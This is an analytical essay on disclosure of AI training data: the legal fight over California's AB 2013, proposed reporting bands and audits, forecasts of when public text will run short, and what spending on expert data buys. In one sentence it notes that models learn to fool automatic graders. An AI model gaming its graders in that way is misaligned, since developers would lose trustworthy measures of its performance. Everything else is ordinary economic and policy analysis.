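Developers argue first that their data mix is a trade secret. In its reply to the Ninth Circuit, xAI wrote that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, according to Popular AI. California's lawyers answered that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. But the law has no explicit exemption for trade secrets, as Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* notes, so a developer can't be sure how much detail the state might later demand.

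A single percentage reveals much less than a list of sources, but a rival could still use it. Meta's researchers trained more than 1,000 models to learn how much rewritten web text helps. If a leading developer disclosed that 60% of its pre-training tokens were synthetic, competitors would know that a high share could work and could skip some similar experiments. NVIDIA publishes far more than a percentage about its models, but it makes most of its money from chips, so it has less to lose by helping other developers.

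Lawsuits give developers another reason to disclose little. Two publishers and a group of authors have filed three suits against the companies behind Grok, alleging that the companies pirated books for training (Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*). In December 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025)). These worries concern particular titles and websites, which a developer could avoid identifying if it reported only its total vendor payments or the synthetic share of its data. But a developer that reported a large amount of rewritten text might soon have to explain whose text its model had rewritten.

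Vendor contracts may also require confidentiality, since a vendor doesn't want one customer to learn what another pays. Reporting one annual total for all vendors would hide the price of each contract, unless one vendor supplied nearly everything, in which case its competitors could work out roughly what it charged.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California in the appeal. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed a brief on the same side with 28 scholars and civil society groups.

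Their argument is stronger for disclosing data sources than for disclosing spending. Someone choosing a chatbot may want to know whether it was trained on medical journals or on another chatbot's output, but knowing what the developer paid its annotators would help little with that choice. A spending figure would be most useful to investors, forecasters and the annotators themselves, and neither AB 2013 nor the EU template was written mainly for them.

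### Coarser figures and ways to check them

Developers could compromise by publishing bands, provided these were much narrower than the EU's bands for text. For pre-training, the bands could be under 10% synthetic, 10% to 25%, 25% to 50%, and over 50%. A rival that saw "25% to 50%" would learn little, because Meta has already reported that the best share of rewritten text is around 30%.

Bands work only if all developers use the same unit and the same definition of synthetic data. Phi-4 would be in the top band by tokens seen in training (at least 55%) but could be in the second by unique tokens (at least 18%). The first-phase data for Soofi S would be in the third band (27%) if question-and-answer text and cleaned-up code count as synthetic, and in the second (15%) if they don't. Ideally, developers would report the synthetic share in both units, with separate figures for pre-training and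 post-training.

Developers could report their spending in bands too, such as under $100 million a year, $100 million to $300 million, $300 million to $1 billion, $1 billion to $3 billion, and over $3 billion. Outsiders could then compare the answers with vendors' revenues. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all reported between $100 million and $300 million for 2026, their combined spending would be at most $1.5 billion. On cautious assumptions, vendors' sales to model developers that year come to at least about $3.3 billion, of which Chinese labs may account for $500 million. The remaining $1.3 billion would have to come from other buyers, which would be a good reason for a regulator to ask for invoices.

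Developers could give a regulator exact figures in confidence. The AI Act already requires most of them to keep technical documentation, including the number and origin of their data points, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The office could ask every frontier developer what share of its training data is synthetic, using one definition, and publish only the average and the range. This would protect confidentiality only if there were enough companies. With only two, a developer whose share was 30% could work out from a published average of 40% that its rival's share was 50%.

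Auditors could check a spending figure fairly easily because they already match invoices to payments, though they would have to split the price of each environment between human work and software.

A synthetic share is harder to check, but an auditor wouldn't need to read the whole corpus. The auditor could pick random positions in the sequence of tokens that the model trained on and trace each one to its source. For a sample of n positions and a true share p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

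Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 40% of the tokens are synthetic and an auditor samples 1,000 positions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to place the share in a band in most cases. The auditor would have to sample tokens rather than documents, because sampling documents would give long synthetic documents too little weight.

This method depends on accurate records. A developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of its training records with the regulator before the auditor chose the sample, which would make later changes detectable. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the records were accurate to begin with, so the auditor would also want the logs of the models that generated the text. Even then, the auditor would miss any chatbot answers that contractors had passed off as their own.

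Without such access, outsiders mostly have to look for contradictions between documents, like the one in Meta's summary, or wait for leaks. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by Surge AI, that listed websites for gig workers to use or avoid while helping to train Claude. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out. It covers a part of Claude's training that Anthropic's EU summary leaves out.

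## What the missing figures do to forecasts of a data shortage

Disclosure rules leave out the figures a forecaster would need to predict when training data will run short. Developers could run short of public text for pre-training, or of experts who still know enough to teach or grade a model. The synthetic share of training data matters mainly for forecasting the shortage of text, and spending on human data matters mainly for forecasting the shortage of experts.

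### The forecast for public text

The standard forecast comes from researchers at Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. The team revised the forecast in 2024. The current version of the full paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), gives a median date of 2028, and the 2024 summary by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Text can be reused, so the date is when a single training run would need the whole stock.

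The estimate of the stock starts with the number of pages in Google's index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token = 438 trillion tokens

A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each of these inputs gives a median of 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues then assume that 10% to 40% of the text is good enough to use, and that repeating it can multiply its value by up to about five. If 20% is usable and repetition triples its value, the result is 306 trillion, close to their published figure of 300 trillion (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). In this example, only about 100 trillion tokens of usable text exist before repetition is counted, although people often quote the 300 trillion as the amount of useful text that exists.

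Both adjustments help explain why the date moved. The 2022 forecast counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality. Later research showed that well-filtered web pages could be better training data than books and papers, and that training on the same text several times did little harm.

For demand, the paper gives equal weight to two projections. One extends the historical growth in training sets, 2.4 times a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from computing power. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and a model makes the best use of its computing with about 20 tokens per parameter, so:

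Tokens = √(20/6 × operations)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need 408 trillion tokens. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 1% as many operations. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years, which again gives a date of 2028.

Developers often train smaller models on more text than this rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the projected date becomes 2027. Developers could instead keep enlarging their models on a fixed amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computing before progress levelled off, enough for almost three more years of progress after the stock was fully used.

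### Training sets since the forecast

Published training sets grew as expected for a year and then stopped growing. In Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes, the largest Llama 3 model of April 2024 has 15 trillion tokens and Qwen3, a year later, has 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many. Another year at that rate would have brought the largest set to 86 trillion. But The Decoder reports 33 trillion for DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the strongest open models of 2026, and DeepSeek's own model card gives only "more than 32T". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well have used 100 trillion tokens or more without disclosing it.

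With S for the stock, D for today's largest training set and g for yearly growth, the time left is:

Years left = ln(S / D) / ln(g)

If D is 33 trillion in mid-2026 and g is 2.5, a stock of 300 trillion lasts 2.4 years, until late 2028.

Microsoft's experience suggests that the stock may be smaller. Microsoft AI (2026) describes pre-training its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of "human-generated data". According to passages from the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion pages and had 794 billion left after removing adult content, piracy and other unwanted material. It then dropped domains with a lot of AI-written text. The 794 billion pages are over three times as many as Villalobos and colleagues estimated were in Google's index. Yet the report's data table, reproduced in finisky's *MAI-Thinking-1*, adds up to only 29.4 trillion unique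 tokens, including code, books and PDFs.

Tripling that to allow for repetition gives 88 trillion tokens, which is below the 90% interval for the stock and would bring the date forward to mid-2027. The comparison is rough because many of the crawled pages were probably copies, Microsoft set its own standard of quality, and it respected websites' requests not to be crawled. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that a developer can simply collect 100 trillion useful tokens.

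The same table shows that subjects would run short of data at different times. Microsoft allowed at most eight passes through any one dataset. The last column below shows when each subject would reach an average of eight passes if training grew 2.5-fold a year with the same mixture and no new text.

| Subject | Unique tokens | Average passes | Years until eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 5.28 | 0.5 |
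| Code | 7.4 trillion | 2.22 | 1.4 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 2.17 | 1.4 |
| Books | 0.6 trillion | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| General web text | 8.1 trillion | 0.55 | 2.9 |
| PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 0.53 | 3.0 |
| Languages other than English | 8.1 trillion | 0.06 | 5.3 |

Mathematics would run short almost five years before multilingual text. It is also one of the easiest subjects for synthetic data, because a program can often check the answer. Shortages also differ between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If the useful stock were divided in the same proportion, only about 4 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens would be Chinese. The Chinese government has a plan, running to 2028, to build national datasets.

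Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private text on social platforms and messaging apps would raise the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens and delay a shortage by about a year and a half, but they doubt that developers could legally use most of it. The Institute for Progress's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025) argues that talk of "peak data" overlooks how much data isn't accessible. If demand for data grows 2.5 times a year, even a million times more data would last only 15 extra years.

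### Where the synthetic share enters

If a constant share s of the training text is synthetic, a run of D tokens needs only (1 − s) × D tokens of human text. Putting that into the formula for the years left and subtracting the original result gives the delay:

Delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

The size of the stock cancels out. Only the synthetic share and the growth rate matter:

| Synthetic share | Delay if g = 2.2 | Delay if g = 2.5 | Delay if g = 3.7 |
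|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 years | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 27% | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 50% | 0.9 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 90% | 2.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |

The lowest growth rate follows from fivefold growth in computing, since the amount of text grows with the square root of computing. The highest is Epoch AI's estimate for language datasets.

These delays are short because growth is exponential. Replacing half the text with synthetic text halves the need for human text, but that need doubles again in about nine months. The synthetic share, which frontier developers keep secret, therefore affects the forecast less than one might expect. Microsoft has reported that synthetic text made up at least 55% of the tokens seen in training for Phi-4, and that it deliberately added none for MAI-Thinking-1. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the difference between those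 shares moves the forecast by about 0.9 years.

### What breaks the formula

A rising synthetic share can delay a shortage much more than a constant one. Suppose 20% of a developer's text is synthetic today and its training sets grow 2.5 times a year. To keep its use of human text level, the developer would have to raise the share to 68% after one year, 87% after two and 95% after three. If it could keep doing this without harming the model, the stock of human text would never run out. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) gives some reason to expect problems as the share nears 100%. In its experiments, going from 90% to 100% synthetic data often hurt performance more than going from 0% to 90%, and having just 2.5% human data helped. A developer might therefore be able to train mostly on synthetic text, but experiments on smaller datasets can't establish how high the share could go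 in a frontier pre-training run.

Because training repeats some text, the forecast depends on whether the share is measured in tokens seen or unique tokens. Phi-4's share of tokens seen gives a delay of 0.9 years, while its much lower share of unique tokens would give only 0.2. Tokens seen is the better match here because the 300 trillion already includes repeated text. A forecast based on a published share of unique tokens could be wrong by most of a year.

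The formula also doesn't account for the human text that synthetic text is made from. Most of the synthetic text in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, for example, is rewritten web pages. In most of *BeyondWeb*'s experiments, half of a 20-billion-token training set was real text and the other half was a rewrite of that same text, so all the knowledge came from 10 billion human tokens. The comparison model was trained on the same 10 billion tokens twice, so the experiments in effect tested whether rewriting text works better than repeating it verbatim.

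It therefore makes more sense to treat rewritten text as adding to the stock of human text than as reducing demand for it. For the small model in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, adding generated versions made the human text worth 2.3 times as much as repetition alone did. If large models gained as much, which nobody has shown, the stock would grow by the same factor and the forecast shortage would come 0.9 years later. Including the same rewritten pages in the synthetic share as well would count their benefit twice.

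Reinforcement learning could change the forecast more than any of this. Suppose total training computing keeps growing fivefold a year, but developers put so much of the increase into reinforcement learning that computing for pre-training only doubles each year. Text use would then grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, a year, and would take 6.4 years to rise from 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, not 2.4. Flat training sets among open developers are consistent with such a shift. They are also consistent with those developers having run out of text they thought worth adding, in which case the shortage has already begun, earlier than forecast.

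### What a billion dollars buys in expert time

Paying people to write would add little to the supply of pre-training data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If those wages came to $300 billion, $1 billion would buy about 0.3 trillion tokens. Even if models were trained on those tokens more than once, they would delay the projected data shortage by only about a day.

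The same money goes much further in post-training, where developers buy skill and not volume:

Hours = spending × share paid to workers / hourly pay

If vendors pay experts two thirds of what they charge, as Mercor does, and experts earn $100 an hour, $1 billion buys 6.7 million hours of work, or about 3,300 people working 2,000 hours each for a year.

| Spending | Share paid out | Hourly pay | Hours | Full-time workers |
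|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | two thirds | $100 | 6.7 million | 3,300 |
| $1 billion | two thirds | $45 | 14.8 million | 7,400 |
| $1 billion | two thirds | $400 | 1.7 million | 800 |
| $1 billion | 44% | $100 | 4.4 million | 2,200 |
| $8 billion | two thirds | $100 | 53 million | 27,000 |
| $100 billion | two thirds | $100 | 667 million | 333,000 |

The 44% is what Mercor would pay out if it reached its target margin for 2030 and had no other direct costs. The $8 billion is OpenAI's reported forecast of its data costs for that year.

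Even spread over every subject, 3,300 full-time experts would be few compared with the members of a single profession, since the United States has more than a million lawyers. Vendors also recruit on a much larger scale. The Cognitive Revolution reported in 2025 that Labelbox was holding over 2,000 AI-run interviews a day, or half a million in a year of 250 working days. Its most sought-after experts were earning more than $250,000 a year, which is $125 an hour for full-time work. Mercor is rumoured to have a few million experts under contract, but only about 30,000 people work on its platform in a given week. If the rumour is right, about 1% of its experts are active in a given week.

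However, some people on a vendor's list may fail the test for a difficult project, and the totals hide shortages in narrow fields. If a hypothetical speciality had 2,000 qualified people worldwide, and one in ten would do this work for five hours a week, they would supply about 50,000 hours a year. At $400 an hour, a developer could buy all of those hours for about $20 million and then find nobody left to hire, however large its budget. Higher pay would draw in a few more people, but training new specialists takes years.

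### Whether expert data will limit progress

Will Depue of OpenAI makes the strongest case for a coming data shortage in *A Stargate for Data*. Depue estimates that total spending with vendors is roughly $7 billion a year and expects labs to spend over $100 billion a year by 2030. Depue argues that the internet gave developers decades of free text that they can't collect a second time. Reinforcement learning let them use another free supply, maths and coding problems with checkable answers, but they are now running short of hard ones. A more efficient learning method could get more out of existing data, but it couldn't recover most of what professionals know about doing their jobs, because that was never written down.

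Depue also argues that data becomes more valuable as models improve. A dataset that increases the share of a job a model can do from 98% to 99% may save its user some time, but one that increases it from 99% to 100% removes the need for a person and so can justify a far higher price. On this view, models lag in accounting and law because developers have less data on those fields than on code.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues the other side by considering a period when AI systems do most AI research themselves and improve their own software quickly. These systems would look for a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. The learning method behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly, so a method developed on digital tasks could plausibly work on office jobs too.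 AI systems could also write the tests, rubrics and practice tasks. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so models could learn from attempts that are better than any expert's demonstration.

Forethought accepts that losing human help would slow the process down. Developers now get much of their improvement in data quality by drawing out what experts already know, and that source would run out once models surpass the experts. Models would also have to learn new research methods without the millions of human-written explanations that teach today's models about existing ones. Forethought expects these problems to no more than double the time the process takes. But it thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the point at which AI systems can do AI research. The two essays therefore agree more about the next few years than their titles suggest.

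They differ mainly over how far a skill learned on one task carries over to others. If it carries over poorly, developers will have to buy data for each job separately. Forethought suggests recording 1,000 people in each job for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience per job. At $100 an hour through a vendor, that would cost about $100 million per job, or $100 billion for 1,000 kinds of job. Spread over several years, that is less than Depue expects labs to spend, and recording people who are already at work could be much cheaper than hiring them. Getting permission may be harder than covering the cost, because companies that see their working methods as an advantage have little reason to let an AI developer record them, and many now buy AI services only if the developer promises not to train on their data.

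Current evidence favours Depue for work without a clear right answer. Models already replace human labellers for some simple judgements, but they learn to fool automatic graders, and developers still pay experts to write grading rubrics. Forethought's case depends on a learning method that nobody has built yet.

### Why rising spending fits both views

If experts are the limit, developers should bid up the price of their time. If models replace them, developers should need fewer expert hours for each improvement. In both cases total spending can rise for years:

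| What to measure | If experts limit progress | If models replace experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the same work | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Expert hours | Rise slowly, because few people qualify | Rise at first, then fall |
| Model attempts per expert hour | Change little | Rise steeply |
| Data spending relative to computing | Rises | Falls |
| Total spending on human data | Rises | Rises, and may later fall |

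Suppose a developer's spending on human data doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion. It may be paying $200 an hour instead of $100 for the same 6.7 million hours, which would be a sign of scarcity. It may have bought twice the hours at the old price, because each rubric now trains a model through thousands of attempts and is therefore better value. Or the hours may not have changed, because vendors now sell more software and pay out one third of their revenue instead of two thirds. Outsiders who see only the total can't tell which of these happened. Depue's forecast has the same difficulty, since it has labs buying more and more data until they no longer need any.

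Comparing spending on data with spending on computing is more informative. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that top labs spent far more on computing than on data, and expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It hasn't reversed, and vendors' sales to developers have grown more slowly than computing costs since 2024. This is evidence against a general shortage that money could relieve, but a developer that had already hired every specialist in a field would also stop increasing its spending there. Replacing people with models also shifts spending from vendors to computing, where Denain and Wu count the cost of generating synthetic data.

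### Which unknowns matter most

For public text, the starting point is 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, a stock of 300 trillion, growth of 2.5 times a year and no synthetic text, which gives 2.4 years. Changing one input at a time gives this ranking:

| Unknown | Range | Years left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in text per training run | 1.41 to 3.7 times a year | 6.4 to 1.7 | 4.7 years |
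| Usable stock | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens | 1.2 to 3.7 | 2.5 years |
| Largest training set today | 33 trillion to 155 trillion tokens | 2.4 to 0.7 | 1.7 years |
| Synthetic share, by tokens seen | 0% to 55% | 2.4 to 3.3 | 0.9 years |
| Spending on newly written text | nothing to $1 billion | 2.4 | about a day |

The largest training set would reach the 155 trillion tokens in December 2026 if it had kept growing 2.4-fold a year after Qwen3. A synthetic share of 90% would tie with the stock for second place, but the published shares for large general-purpose models are well below 90%.

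Developers could settle the third unknown by publishing a single number, but current rules don't require it. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* has a tick beside "More than 10 trillion tokens". The technical report gives the figure as 30 trillion, so a forecaster who assumed 10 trillion would put the date of a data shortage 1.2 years too late.

For expert work, too, other unknowns matter more than the budget. Estimates of what developers paid vendors in 2026 range from $3.3 billion to $7.7 billion, a factor of a little over two. Hourly pay ranges from $45 to $400, which changes the number of hours a given budget buys by a factor of about nine. The amount of experience a model needs could matter far more. If a model could learn a job from three years of recorded work, as a human trainee might, instead of 300, the same budget would cover a hundred times as many jobs.
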